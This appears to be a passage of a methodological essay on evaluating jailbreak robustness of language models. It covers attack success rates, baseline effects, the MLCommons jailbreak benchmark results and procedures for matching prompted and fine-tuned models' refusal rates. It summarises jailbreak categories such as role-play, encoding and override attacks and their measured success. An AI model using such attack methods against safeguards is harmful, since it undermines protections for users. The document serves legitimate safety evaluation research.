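### One attack, equal shifts, very different success rates

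Now let the attack shift both models in the example by exactly 1.0. By construction, neither resists it better than the other on the latent scale. The prompted model's success rate becomes

$$\Phi(-0.84 + 1.0) = \Phi(0.16) \approx 56\%,$$

and the trained model's becomes

$$\Phi(-2.05 + 1.0) = \Phi(-1.05) \approx 15\%.$$

The 41-point gap comes entirely from the baselines. A team that reported only ASR would conclude that prompted refusals are nearly four times as easy to break. Subtracting the baselines would not correct this, since the resilience gaps are 36 points for the prompted model and 13 for the trained one. The flip rates, about 45% and 13%, also make the prompted model look much weaker. The odds ratio errs in the other direction and makes the trained model look weaker, at 8.4 compared with 5.2 for the prompted model.

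The same shift produces a different number of points at every starting rate:

| Answered without attack | Answered after a shift of 1.0 | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 8 points |
| 2% | 15% | 13 points |
| 10% | 39% | 29 points |
| 20% | 56% | 36 points |
| 50% | 84% | 34 points |
| 80% | 97% | 17 points |
| 95% | 99.6% | 5 points |

The top of the table shows a floor effect. A model that almost never answers has most of its requests far below the threshold, so an attack that shifts all of them moves only a few across. The bottom shows a ceiling effect, where a model that already answers nearly everything has few refusals left to remove. Most safety comparisons involve models near the floor, because developers tune their models to refuse nearly all plain harmful requests. A strongly trained model can then look resilient under a weak attack only because it started far from the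 threshold, and a stronger attack may suddenly raise its answer rate.

Real models show the same distortion. In the blank-image experiment, the picture made both Qwen3-VL-2B and Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking stricter, shifting their refusal thresholds by almost equal amounts (0.73 and 0.76, averaged over harmful and harmless requests). Refusals of harmful requests rose by 7 points for Qwen (from 90.1% to 96.8%) and 18 for Kimi (from 71.0% to 89.2%), while refusals of harmless requests rose by 34 points for Qwen (from 40.0% to 74.1%) and 17 for Kimi (from 5.8% to 23.0%). The picture's effect on Kimi would therefore look nearly three times as large as its effect on Qwen if only harmful requests were tested, but half as large if only harmless ones were.

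Even on the latent scale, Qwen's shift differs between harmless requests (0.90) and harmful ones (0.57), whereas moving a single threshold would produce equal shifts. The two values are still much closer than the rises of 34 and 7 percentage points. For Kimi, though, the rises in percentage points are more alike than the latent shifts (0.83 and 0.68). These two models give some reason to take the latent scale seriously, but none to treat it as the true one.

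### Interactions that disappear when the scale changes

In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. "The attack hurts the prompted model more than the trained model" is a claim about an interaction between the attack and how the model was aligned.

Psychologists have known for decades that such claims are fragile. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) imagines a memory experiment in which people try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions, and recall falls further in one condition than in the other. The experimenter cares about the quality of the stored memory, which the probability of a correct answer measures only indirectly, so whether people forget faster in that condition depends on how the two are related. Loftus drew four rising curves that could link them. Under two of the curves, people do forget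 faster in that condition. Under another, they forget equally fast in both, and under the last, they forget faster in the other condition.

Knowing that the curve is S-shaped, like the normal curve, doesn't help unless we also know its exact form. Loftus argued that if we know only that the curve rises, we can trust a difference in effect only if the lines cross. The lines don't cross in the jailbreak example, because the prompted model answers more requests than the trained one both before and during the attack. A suitable choice of scale can therefore make either model's loss the larger one.

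Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example. On a 100-kilometre drive, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but going from 60 to 70 saves only about 14, so equal increases in speed save unequal amounts of time. Wagenmakers and colleagues treat floor and ceiling effects as one symptom of this wider problem, which can appear even when no rate is near 0% or 100%. Moving both models' rates to the middle of the range would therefore reduce the distortion in a jailbreak comparison but not remove it.

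There is no neutral scale for comparing success rates. In *The Problem with Interactions*, Grossmann (2025) takes three cells of a two-by-two table of success rates and calculates what the fourth would be if there were no interaction. Four standard statistical models give four different values, from 40% to about 53%.

The same exercise on the jailbreak example gives a much wider range. The prompted model's rate of harmful answers rises from 20% to 50%, and the trained model's rate starts at 2%. If "equally hurt" means an equal resilience gap, the trained model should end at 32%. The expected figure is 39% for equal flip rates, 11% for equal latent shifts, 7.5% for equal odds ratios, and 5% if harmful answers multiply by the same factor of 2.5. The trained model actually ended at 30%, which is better than expected by the first two standards and far worse by the other three.

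Rohrer and Arslan (2021) argue that the choice of scale should depend on the decision being made. In their simulated example, a mentoring programme lowers the share of employees who quit from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers. The programme prevents far more resignations per hundred people on site, so a company trying to keep staff now should spend its money there. On the logit scale (the logarithm of the odds), the effect is larger for remote workers, which might reasonably matter more to a company that expects the on-site staff's troubles to pass. For jailbreaks, someone counting the harmful answers that reach users should use percentage points. Someone studying how an attack acts on a model needs a scale that reflects the mechanism, and nobody has yet established which scale does.

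Some comparisons come out the same on every scale that preserves the order of the rates. If the trained model had gone from 2% to 60% while the prompted model went from 20% to 50%, the trained model's loss would be larger on any such scale, because it would have started safer and ended less safe.

When two models start at the same rate, every measure that rises with the number of harmful answers ranks them the same way. Suppose the team had reworded its prompt until the prompted model also answered 2% of plain requests, and the attack had then raised that rate to 40%, compared with 30% for the trained model. The prompted and trained models would have resilience gaps of 38 and 28 points, flip rates of 39% and 29%, odds ratios of 33 and 21, and latent shifts of 1.80 and 1.53. The prompted model would now look weaker on all five measures. The main reason to match the baselines before attacking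 is that the ranking then doesn't depend on the choice of measure, which the team can't justify from the data.

### What MLCommons found by subtracting the baseline

The resilience gap has become the main measure of a large public benchmark. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, introduced the measure in October 2025 in version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. A year later, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) published the first complete run in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*.

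In this paired design, every system receives each of 264 seed prompts (24 for each of 11 kinds of hazard) in plain form and again after a jailbreak has rewritten it. The generation settings, the judge and the definition of an unsafe response stay the same. The run covered eight open-weight systems, three with 31 billion parameters or fewer and five larger, and the results include eleven attacks. Across all systems and attacks, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain prompts to 18.65% on jailbroken ones, a resilience gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three smaller systems had an average gap of about 21 points.

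Three of the larger systems (Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that a system may recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse whatever is inside, or may fail to decode a scrambled request and reply with something harmless. The judge may also miss harmful content in a reply that is itself encoded. The results don't show which of these explanations apply, and only the first involves resisting attacks. The flip-rate shortcut also can't be used for these systems, because some of their responses must have gone from unsafe to safe and the shortcut would give a flip rate below zero.

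The gap also varied widely between hazards:

| Hazard | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe under attack | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent Crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 points |
| Indiscriminate Weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 points |
| Child Sexual Exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 points |
| Non-Violent Crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 points |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 points |
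| Sexual Content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points |
| All eleven hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 points |

Violent Crimes had the lowest baseline and the largest gap, while Sexual Content had the highest baseline and the only negative gap. Maple and colleagues explain part of the pattern by saying that hazards refused most often have the most refusals to bypass, and that high-baseline hazards have "less room to move". Lack of room can't explain much here, because Sexual Content started at 20.31%, with nearly 80 points above it, and an equal latent shift would produce a bigger gap from there than from Violent Crimes' lower baseline. If Sexual Content had shifted as far as Violent Crimes did (about 1.19), it would have ended at roughly 64% instead of 17.67%. Either the attacks must have affected the two hazards differently, or the judge scored them differently, or both.

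The baseline figures are also less precise than their two decimal places suggest. With 24 seeds and eight systems, each hazard has 192 plain responses if every system replied once to each seed. The 1.56% for Violent Crimes would then be three unsafe responses, and the 20.31% for Sexual Content would be 39. The standard error on 39 out of 192 is about 3 points even if the responses are independent, so the negative gap of 2.64 points could easily be noise. The 15-point gap for Violent Crimes is unlikely to be noise, but its odds ratio and latent shift would change noticeably with two or five unsafe baseline responses instead of three.

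The ranking of hazards in these results also depends on the measure. Non-Violent Crimes has a larger resilience gap than Child Sexual Exploitation (11.59 points against 9.57), but a smaller shift on the latent scale (0.52 against 0.58) and a smaller odds ratio (2.6 against 3.2). These differences are too small to support any conclusion about the two hazards, but they show that a published ranking could easily have been reversed by using a different measure.

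### What the subtraction repairs

Subtracting the baseline improves on raw ASR by removing credit for harmful answers that a system was already giving. When a system goes from 18% unsafe to 20%, for example, a reader can see that the jailbreak added little. Comparing each seed's results with and without the jailbreak also removes much of the variation between easy and hard requests.

The subtraction doesn't make systems with different baselines comparable. In the invented example, an equal latent shift of 1.0 gave gaps of 36 and 13 points, and the gap alone doesn't show where each model started. A model that answers every harmful request has a gap of zero, the same as one that never answers any. MLCommons avoids the worst of this problem by grading systems on their unsafe rate under attack relative to a reference system, and reporting the gap next to the grade.

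Judging errors also survive. Suppose the judge misses a share $m$ of unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe ones. If the true unsafe rate is $u$, the measured rate is

$$(1-m)\,u + f\,(1-u).$$

If the judge's error rates $m$ and $f$ are the same with and without the attack, subtraction removes the constant $f$, but the measured gap is still the true gap multiplied by $1-m-f$. If both error rates were 10%, a true gap of 30 points would be measured as 24. If the error rates differ between conditions, the measured gap can be larger or smaller than the true one.

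On a calibration set of 859 human-labelled responses, the MLCommons judge missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as unsafe. It must have flagged a smaller share of safe responses in the main run, because a judge with that error rate would report at least 37.9% of all responses as unsafe, and the benchmark reported 11.08% and 18.65%. How much smaller is unknown. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the absolute rates as precise. They add that the errors may vary between conditions, in which case they would not cancel when the conditions are compared.

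The way MLCommons chose its seed prompts also affects the baselines. A prompt qualified only if at least two of twelve screening systems had answered it unsafely. The team then kept those that most systems had handled safely, and two reviewers picked the ones that looked easiest to rewrite as jailbreaks. This selection makes sense for testing attacks, since a jailbreak has no refusal to overcome if every system already answers the prompt. But it also means that 11.08% is not an estimate of how often these systems answer harmful requests in general, so it would be wrong to use it as a baseline for other requests.

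### Three questions that need different comparisons

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates (ASRs) often don't support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer or which attack works better. Someone comparing a safety prompt with fine-tuning usually also wants to know whether one alignment method produces refusals that are harder to break. These three questions need different experiments, but people tend to read a single table of ASRs as an answer to all of them.

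To decide which system is safer to deploy, the team should test each one exactly as it would ship, without matching baselines, because the starting refusal rate is part of what users get. In the invented example, the trained model gives fewer harmful answers than the prompted model both without the attack (2% against 20%) and under it (30% against 50%). It is therefore safer whatever share of harmful requests arrive as jailbreaks, and its larger latent shift is no reason to prefer the prompted model. The team should also consider how often each system refuses harmless requests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, takes a similar approach. It ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Making the four models refuse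 equally often first would spoil the ranking, because buyers can't purchase the adjusted versions.

When two jailbreaks are run against the same model, they share a baseline, so it doesn't affect their ranking. If one gets 50% from the prompted model and the other gets 35%, the first is stronger on every measure in the table, at least against that model. In the MLCommons run, role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, while encoding tricks, direct overrides and small perturbations of the text produced them between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. It is still useful to report the baseline beside such figures, because 11.08% of responses were unsafe before any attack, which suggests that an attack with a rate of 12.0% added almost nothing on average. Other factors can also distort rankings, including the number of attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*,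 Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) reversed the order of two attacks by changing how many attempts each got and how those attempts were arranged.

Matching is necessary only for comparing how well alignment methods resist attack at equal alignment strength. More attack data on an unmatched pair can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the baseline. Setting both models to the same alignment strength rules out the baseline as an explanation for any difference in resistance. Statistical adjustment, such as regression on the baseline, is an alternative, but it depends on a choice of scale that matching mostly avoids. Alignment strength includes over-refusal, so the models' over-refusal rates have to match too.

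### Is strength part of the method?

Someone choosing between fine-tuning and prompting may object that matching the models' refusal rates removes the difference they want to measure. If fine-tuning usually produces a model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and prompting usually produces one that refuses 80%, the extra 18 points are a benefit of fine-tuning that a matched comparison would hide.

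This argument is right for a deployment decision, so that decision should use unmatched systems. It is weaker as an argument about methods in general, because the 80% and 98% refusal rates partly reflect how much refusal each developer happened to aim for. A different pair of developers might have produced the opposite ranking.

A model can also easily gain strength by refusing more harmless requests. Suppose the prompted model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, while the trained model refuses 98% and 40%. In signal detection theory, their $d'$ values are 2.12 and 2.31, so the trained model separates harmful from harmless requests only slightly better. But its threshold for refusing is much lower, at −0.90 compared with 0.22. Most of the trained model's extra strength would therefore come from refusing more requests of both kinds, which a firmer prompt might also have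 achieved.

*ASGuard* (2025), which proposes its own defence, reports that a rival method, Circuit Breaker, reduced one attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 to 0%. However, Circuit Breaker's score on a separate robustness measure fell to 30.6 because of over-refusal, compared with 71.8 for the proposed defence. Some versions of plain supervised fine-tuning also reached 0%, but with extreme over-refusal or a large loss of general knowledge. A model that refused every message would also reach 0%, so that figure alone should not be counted as resistance to jailbreaks.

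The objection is strongest where one method can't reach a given strength without refusing too many harmless requests. Suppose no wording of the prompt makes the model refuse more than 90% of harmful requests without also refusing a third of harmless ones, while fine-tuning reaches 98% and refuses few harmless ones. The difference then comes from the methods rather than the developers' choices. The team should report it as a separate finding, along with the wordings and training runs it tried, and compare resistance to attack only over the range of strengths that both methods can reach.

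## Setting two models to the same refusal rate

To compare a system-prompted model and a fine-tuned model at equal alignment strength, a team has to adjust at least one of them first. The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick one underlying model and one safety text, and build both models from them.
2. Decide which rates have to match and how large a difference is acceptable.
3. Adjust one model until the rates agree on a set of tuning prompts.
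4. Measure both models again on held-out prompts, which played no part in the adjustment.
5. Leave both models as they are and attack them.

The attacks come last because a team that has already seen attack results could keep adjusting until it liked the ranking.

### One underlying model and one safety text

Starting both models from the same weights avoids the problem in the student's experiment, where RealSafe and the prompted DeepSeek model had different parents.

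The parent model's refusal rate also has to be low enough to leave room to raise it. Qwen3-8B is a poor choice because it refuses nearly all plain harmful requests even without a safety prompt. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 is a better choice, since it answered most of those requests in *Refuse without Refusal*. A base model also leaves room, but it hasn't been trained to put a system prompt above the user's message, which would put the system-prompted model at a disadvantage.

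The safety text sets out what to refuse and how. The system-prompted model receives this text in its prompt, and the fine-tuned model's training examples should follow the same rules. If the prompt covers fraud and weapons while the training examples cover only weapons, the team might still find a setting where both models refuse 88% of harmful requests, but the models would be refusing different requests.

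The fine-tuned model also needs a fixed system prompt, even if the prompt contains nothing about safety. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of how to reduce over-refusal, used the default system prompt for the Qwen2.5 models, which introduces the model as a helpful assistant, and no system prompt for Llama 3 8B. Either choice works if the team keeps it the same during training, matching and attack.

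### Which rates to match

Matching only the baseline refusal rate is easy but often misleading. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) proposes a way to edit weights so that a model refuses chosen topics, and compares it with plain fine-tuning on refusals. Across six models and five categories of harm, the fine-tuned models refused 93% to 100% of harmful prompts and 18.6% to 99.2% of harmless ones. A team could match a fine-tuned model that refuses 95% of harmful requests with a system-prompted model that does the same, then credit training with resistance that comes from refusing nearly everything. Matching only the over-refusal rate can also mislead, because two models that each refuse 9% of harmless requests might refuse 70% and 95% of harmful ones.

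Some questions call for leaving one rate free. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* compares over-refusal between methods, so it first tuned a rival method, SCANS, to a comparable level of safety. SCANS adds a "refusal vector" to a model's internal activations, and the weight on that vector had to be 0.1 for Llama 3 8B, 1.0 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. Equal settings don't mean equal strength when the weights span a thirtyfold range, so a team should match measured behaviour instead. In a jailbreak comparison, though, both rates have to match, because a difference in either could explain a difference in resistance.

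The target should also be well below 100%. Refusal rates of 99% and 99.9% differ by less than a point, which few test sets could detect, but on the normal latent scale they are nearly as far apart as 80% and 95%. A match is much easier to verify at a target between about 85% and 95%. The two models could rank differently at different refusal rates, so a team should match them at two or three rates if possible.

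### Adjusting a prompt

Rewording the system prompt is the obvious way to adjust the model's refusal rate, but it gives only coarse control. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) put the same formatting instructions into system prompts in five styles, and Qwen-2.5-7B followed between 56.8% and 63.8% of the instructions, depending on the style. Rewording can also change what a safety prompt covers. Adding "Refuse when in doubt" makes a prompt firmer, whereas a longer list of banned topics makes it broader, but both may raise the overall refusal rate by the same amount.

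A second way to adjust the refusal rate is to add sample conversations to the prompt. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, this strengthened some prompts and weakened others. The samples also teach the model a style of refusing, which may affect the judge, and they add text that an attacker can imitate.

Neither control lets a team move a refusal rate by two points on purpose. Dong and colleagues offer a finer one, which they call system prompt strength. At each token the model runs twice on the same conversation, once with the chosen system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". Each run produces logits, the raw scores for every possible next token before the model converts them to probabilities. Call them $z^{\text{sys}}$ and $z^{\text{def}}$. The next token then comes from

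$$\text{softmax}\big(z^{\text{sys}} + \alpha\,(z^{\text{sys}} - z^{\text{def}})\big),$$

where softmax is the usual conversion from scores to probabilities. At $\alpha = 0$ the prompt works as normal, and larger values exaggerate whatever difference the prompt makes.

Suppose the next token begins either a refusal or an answer. The model refuses with probability 60% (odds of 1.5) under the safety prompt and 20% (odds of 0.25) under the default prompt, so the safety prompt multiplies the odds by 6. Setting $\alpha = 1$ multiplies them by 6 again, which gives odds of 9 and a refusal probability of 90%. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ gives about 79%. Values between $-1$ and 0 should weaken the prompt, though Dong and colleagues report only values of 0 and above.

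They tested the method on OffTopicEval, which tells a model to act as a specialist, such as a medical assistant, and counts how often it refuses questions outside its subject. They tried two contrasts, one with the default prompt and one with a negative prompt describing an assistant that answers everything regardless of its role. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Setting | Off-topic questions refused | Adversarial off-topic questions refused | On-topic questions accepted |
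|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 17.9% | 1.4% | 98.9% |
| Default contrast, α = 1 | 60.6% | 15.4% | 72.5% |
| Default contrast, α = 2 | 80.7% | 30.4% | 43.9% |
| Negative contrast, α = 1 | 44.1% | 3.1% | 98.2% |
| Negative contrast, α = 2 | 55.3% | 3.5% | 97.1% |
| Negative contrast, α = 3 | 62.8% | 4.8% | 96.2% |

The paper's headline rise of 45 points, from 17.9% to 62.8%, comes from the negative contrast. Refusals of adversarial questions, which are written to trick the model into answering, rose by only 3.4 points at the same setting.

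The default contrast at α = 1 and the negative contrast at α = 3 refuse nearly the same share of plain off-topic questions. The default contrast refuses about three times as many adversarial ones, so it would look much more robust if we matched only the first rate. But it also refuses 27% of legitimate questions, compared with 4% for the negative contrast. Both use the same weights and specialist prompt, and most of the apparent robustness may just be a greater tendency to refuse. The test used off-topic questions rather than harmful ones, but I expect the same problem with jailbreaks.

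Contrast doesn't always shift refusal rates in the same direction. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the negative contrast at α = 3 lowered refusals of off-topic questions from 65.5% to 53.4% and raised acceptance of on-topic ones from 53.3% to 78.4%. A team therefore has to measure both rates at every setting it considers.

High values of α also make the model less capable. When Dong and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to play a strong student, its accuracy on maths problems fell from 83.5% at α = 0 to 65.5% at α = 2. A less capable model may fail to produce a harmful answer because it can't, and a judge could count that as resistance. The method also roughly doubles the computation and needs access to the logits, which rules out most closed models. Any attack result applies to the prompt combined with this sampling method, not to an ordinary system prompt. Adjusting the training and leaving the prompt alone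 is cleaner where possible.

### Adjusting the training

Adding safety examples has a strong effect at first, but the effect then levels off. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, built the Egida dataset from 2,949 harmful requests, which they expanded to 61,830 by wrapping them in jailbreaks. They collected each model's own unsafe answers, paired them with safe replies from other models, and trained on the pairs with DPO. They tested the models on topics and attack styles that were not in the training data.

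Training on all the available pairs cut the attack success rate by 10 to 30 percentage points. For three of the four models, most of the gain came from the first 2,000 examples, while Qwen-2.5-7B improved at a roughly constant rate. The choice of parent model mattered more than its size. With 1,000 examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 became safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5.

Over-refusal followed a different curve. Llama 3.1 70B's refusal rate on OR-Bench's harmless prompts was fairly stable up to about 2,000 examples, then passed 20% near 4,000. In longer runs, which added data from other sources, Llama 3.1 8B refused about 35% of the full set and 70% of the hard subset after training on 50,000 examples, while Qwen 2.5 72B hardly changed. Past the first few thousand examples, extra data may add over-refusal and little else, so a team should look for its match on the steep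 early part of the curve.

These curves show success rates under attack, so they don't give the baseline refusal rate at each dose. The training data also contained jailbreaks, so adding Egida examples trains a model to resist attacks as well as to refuse more in general. A system-prompted model gets no such training against attacks. For a matched comparison, the training requests should be plain ones without jailbreaks.

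Choosing a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, gives finer control over the refusal rate from a single run. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* saved a checkpoint every two steps in 50-step runs. However, an early checkpoint has been trained on less of the data, so its refusals may be less consistent across topics than those of a finished model with the same overall refusal rate.

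Scaling the weight update needs no further training at all. If the parent has weights $\theta$ and the fine-tuned model has $\theta'$, the team can build

$$\theta_\lambda = \theta + \lambda(\theta' - \theta)$$

and vary $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. *C-ΔΘ* treats refusal-only fine-tuning as having no strength setting, but this formula supplies one whenever the parent's weights are available. The refusal rate need not rise in proportion to $\lambda$, and the models in between are blends that no training run produced.

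Mixing in harmless data changes the balance between the two rates. When Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues replaced part of the Egida data with general preference data, every mixture made the model less safe, so they advise against mixing. That advice suits a team that only wants a low ASR, but a team trying to match two models can use the effect. The type of harmless data also matters. Harmless requests modelled on the harmful ones, like those Xue and colleagues used, can cut over-refusal while only slightly reducing baseline refusals.

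More steps or a larger $\lambda$ tends to raise both refusal rates, but well-chosen harmless data can lower one much more than the other. Matching both rates will often require adjusting the data as well as the number of steps or $\lambda$.

### Training the prompt itself into the weights

Even after this tuning, ordinary safety training differs in content from a safety prompt, because the training examples cover particular topics and their refusals have a particular style. Context distillation removes most of that difference, which makes it the cleanest design for the comparison. The teacher (here the system-prompted model) and the student (the copy being trained) start from identical weights, as in *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), so both finished models come from the same original model and the same safety text.

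The on-policy version trains the student on its own replies. The student answers a request $u$ without the safety prompt $s$. The teacher, with the prompt in place, then assigns probabilities to each next token in that reply, and training reduces

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{u,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid u)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid u, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid s, u, y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

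where $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $y_{<t}$ is the reply up to token $t$. Keeping the teacher frozen helps. On a medical task in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, the student reached 56.8% accuracy with a frozen teacher and 50.0% with a teacher that changed along with it.

The training requests should include harmless ones but no jailbreaks. A student trained on jailbroken requests learns to copy the prompted model's replies to them, including the harmful answers. The two models would then resist attacks about equally because of this training.

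Distillation doesn't guarantee equal refusal rates. *Prompt Baking* (Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) found that distilled models came within 8% of the prompted ones on instruction-following tests. A student can also overshoot the prompted model. On a safety task in the on-policy study, Llama-3.2-3B scored 30.7% without the prompt, 69.5% with it and 83.1% after distillation. The task was to classify statements as hateful or not, so these scores don't measure refusals directly. The student was trained on the task's training data while the prompted model had only instructions, which may explain the overshoot. Choosing the checkpoint by test accuracy will also have inflated the student's score.

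Another reason the student could refuse more often than the prompted teacher is that this loss favours the teacher's most likely replies. If the teacher refuses a request 80% of the time, the student might always refuse it.

Researchers can match the two refusal rates by saving checkpoints during fine-tuning and picking one that refuses as often as the prompted model. Bhargava and colleagues call stopping early "half-baking". When they distilled a prompt that told the model to always be sad, the negative sentiment of its replies rose smoothly during training from the unprompted level to the prompted one. They also found that giving a distilled model its original prompt again often strengthened the effect, so the fine-tuned model has to be tested without the safety prompt.

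Context distillation tests only whether the same instructions resist attack better in the weights or in the context. Conventional training on thousands of varied examples might produce refusals that are harder to break, or easier. A team with the budget could set a prompted, a distilled and a conventionally trained model to the same refusal rate. The difference in jailbreak success between the prompted and distilled models would then show the effect of where the instructions are, and the difference between the distilled and conventionally trained models would show the effect of the richer training.

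### Finding the checkpoint

Suppose a prompted model refuses 88% of harmful requests and 9% of harmless ones. The team fine-tunes a copy of the parent model and measures the refusal rates of two checkpoints on its tuning prompts.

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 88% | 9% |
| Fine-tuned, step 500 | 84% | 6% |
| Fine-tuned, step 1,000 | 91% | 12% |

A straight line between the checkpoints reaches 88% at step

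$$500 + 500 \times \frac{88 - 84}{91 - 84} \approx 790.$$

The same line predicts about 9.5% over-refusal at step 790, close to the prompted model's 9%. The prediction is only a guide, since interpolating on the latent scale gives about step 760 and matching over-refusal alone gives step 750. The team should therefore measure several checkpoints between 750 and 790.

The team then has to measure the chosen model's refusal rate on new prompts. With 200 tuning prompts, a refusal rate near 88% has a standard error of about 2.3 points. If the team tries several checkpoints and keeps the one that measures exactly 88%, it has chosen partly on sampling error, and the true rate may be a few points away.

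### When no checkpoint matches both rates

Suppose the prompted model refuses 15% of harmless requests instead of 9%, and still refuses 88% of harmful ones. The trained model's checkpoint at step 790 matches the 88% rate but refuses only 9.5% of harmless requests. If the team trains on to step 1,250, the trained model refuses 15% of harmless requests but also 94% of harmful ones. It separates harmful from harmless requests better than the prompted model does, so the team can't match both rates by changing the number of training steps.

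The team can try a second control, such as a more precise prompt or a new run with fewer harmless examples. If that fails, it should attack both checkpoints and report all four columns:

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | ASR, case A | ASR, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 88% | 15% | 40% | 40% |
| Fine-tuned, step 790 | 88% | 9.5% | 30% | 46% |
| Fine-tuned, step 1,250 | 94% | 15% | 22% | 33% |

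In case A, the trained model resists jailbreaks better than the prompted model at both checkpoints. The result at step 790 is more convincing because, without a jailbreak, the trained model refuses no more harmful requests than the prompted model and fewer harmless ones, so its advantage can't come from a general tendency to refuse more.

In case B the ranking depends on which rate the team matched. The prompted model does better than the step 790 checkpoint, possibly because it refuses more requests of every kind. It does worse than the step 1,250 checkpoint, possibly because that checkpoint started with a higher refusal rate. The team should report that it found no clear difference at equal strength, and can then move on to the statistical adjustments for models whose refusal rates it can't make equal.

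### Showing that two rates are equal

To establish that two refusal rates match, a team can use equivalence testing, in which it declares a margin $m$ in advance and has to show that the true difference is smaller than $m$. A significance test that finds no difference isn't enough, because with a small enough test set it will almost never detect one.

The standard method, described in the primer *Equivalence Tests*, uses two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests whether the difference is above $-m$, and the other tests whether it is below $+m$. The team may claim equivalence only if both results are significant. At 5% significance, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between $-m$ and $+m$.

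Suppose the prompted model refuses 88.0% of 1,000 held-out harmful requests, the trained model refuses 88.6%, and their results differ on 8% of the requests. The standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points, so the 90% interval runs from −0.9 to 2.1 points. This is within a margin of ±3 points, so the models pass the equivalence test. With the same percentages but only 200 requests, the interval would run from −2.7 to 3.9 points, and they would fail. An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference in either case.

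If both models truly refuse a share $p$ of requests and their results are unrelated, the number of prompts each model needs is

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta/2})^2 \; 2p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

$\alpha$ is the significance level and $1-\beta$ is the power, the chance that two truly equal models pass. For 5% significance and 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.645 and 1.282. At 90% refusal, showing equality within 3 points takes about 1,700 independent prompts per model, and within 5 points about 620. For a success rate of 85% and a margin of 10 points, the formula gives 219 people per group, matching an example from UC Davis Health.

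Sending both models the same prompts usually reduces the number of prompts needed. The share of prompts on which they disagree then replaces $2p(1-p)$ in the formula. With 8% disagreement, a 3-point margin takes about 760 prompts and a 5-point margin about 270. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared compressed models with their originals and found that pairing cut the number needed about fourfold overall. A prompted and a fine-tuned model probably disagree more often than a compressed model and its original, so the reduction should be smaller.

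Singh's sample sizes are too small for the stated 80% power because they were calculated with 0.84 instead of the 1.282 in the formula above. Using 0.84 would be right for a single one-sided test, but here two truly equal models can fail on either side, so they would pass only about 60% of the time.

These requirements are large compared with the available sets of harmful requests. Larsen's pooled collection of 876 requests could support a 3-point margin only if the two models differed on at most about 9% of them and the team tuned on different data. Over-refusal needs its own test with a similar number of harmless prompts. If the two tests are independent and each has 80% power, a perfectly matched pair passes both only 64% of the time, so planning for 90% power in each makes sense.

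The margin should depend on how much the remaining difference could distort the attack results. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points because the gaps of interest were 30 to 48 points, and repeated its tests at 3 and 7 points. For jailbreaks, the distortion can be roughly estimated on the latent scale. If one model refuses 88% of plain requests and the other 91%, an attack that shifts both by 1.0 on that scale gets answers to 43% of requests from the first and 37% from the second. A 3-point mismatch could therefore produce a 6-point difference in ASR on its own. With refusal rates of 95% and 98%, the difference would be 11 points, so models with very high refusal rates need a tighter margin. Showing that two models near 98% agree within 1 point takes about 3,400 unpaired prompts per model.

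Two models with the same overall refusal rate can still refuse different requests. In Singh's 1,707 model-and-task comparisons, 145 showed identical accuracy, and in 128 of those the two models got different items right. Two models that both refuse 88% of harmful requests might likewise differ in how often they refuse requests about fraud and weapons. The team should report how often the models disagree on individual requests and check the refusal rates for each type of harm. It should also declare its equivalence margin before testing, since none of the 16 published equivalence claims in Singh's audit had a margin declared in advance.

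### Why one training run is not enough

A number called the random seed controls the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) produced 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They repeated every training run with five seeds and sent each checkpoint 440 unsafe instructions.

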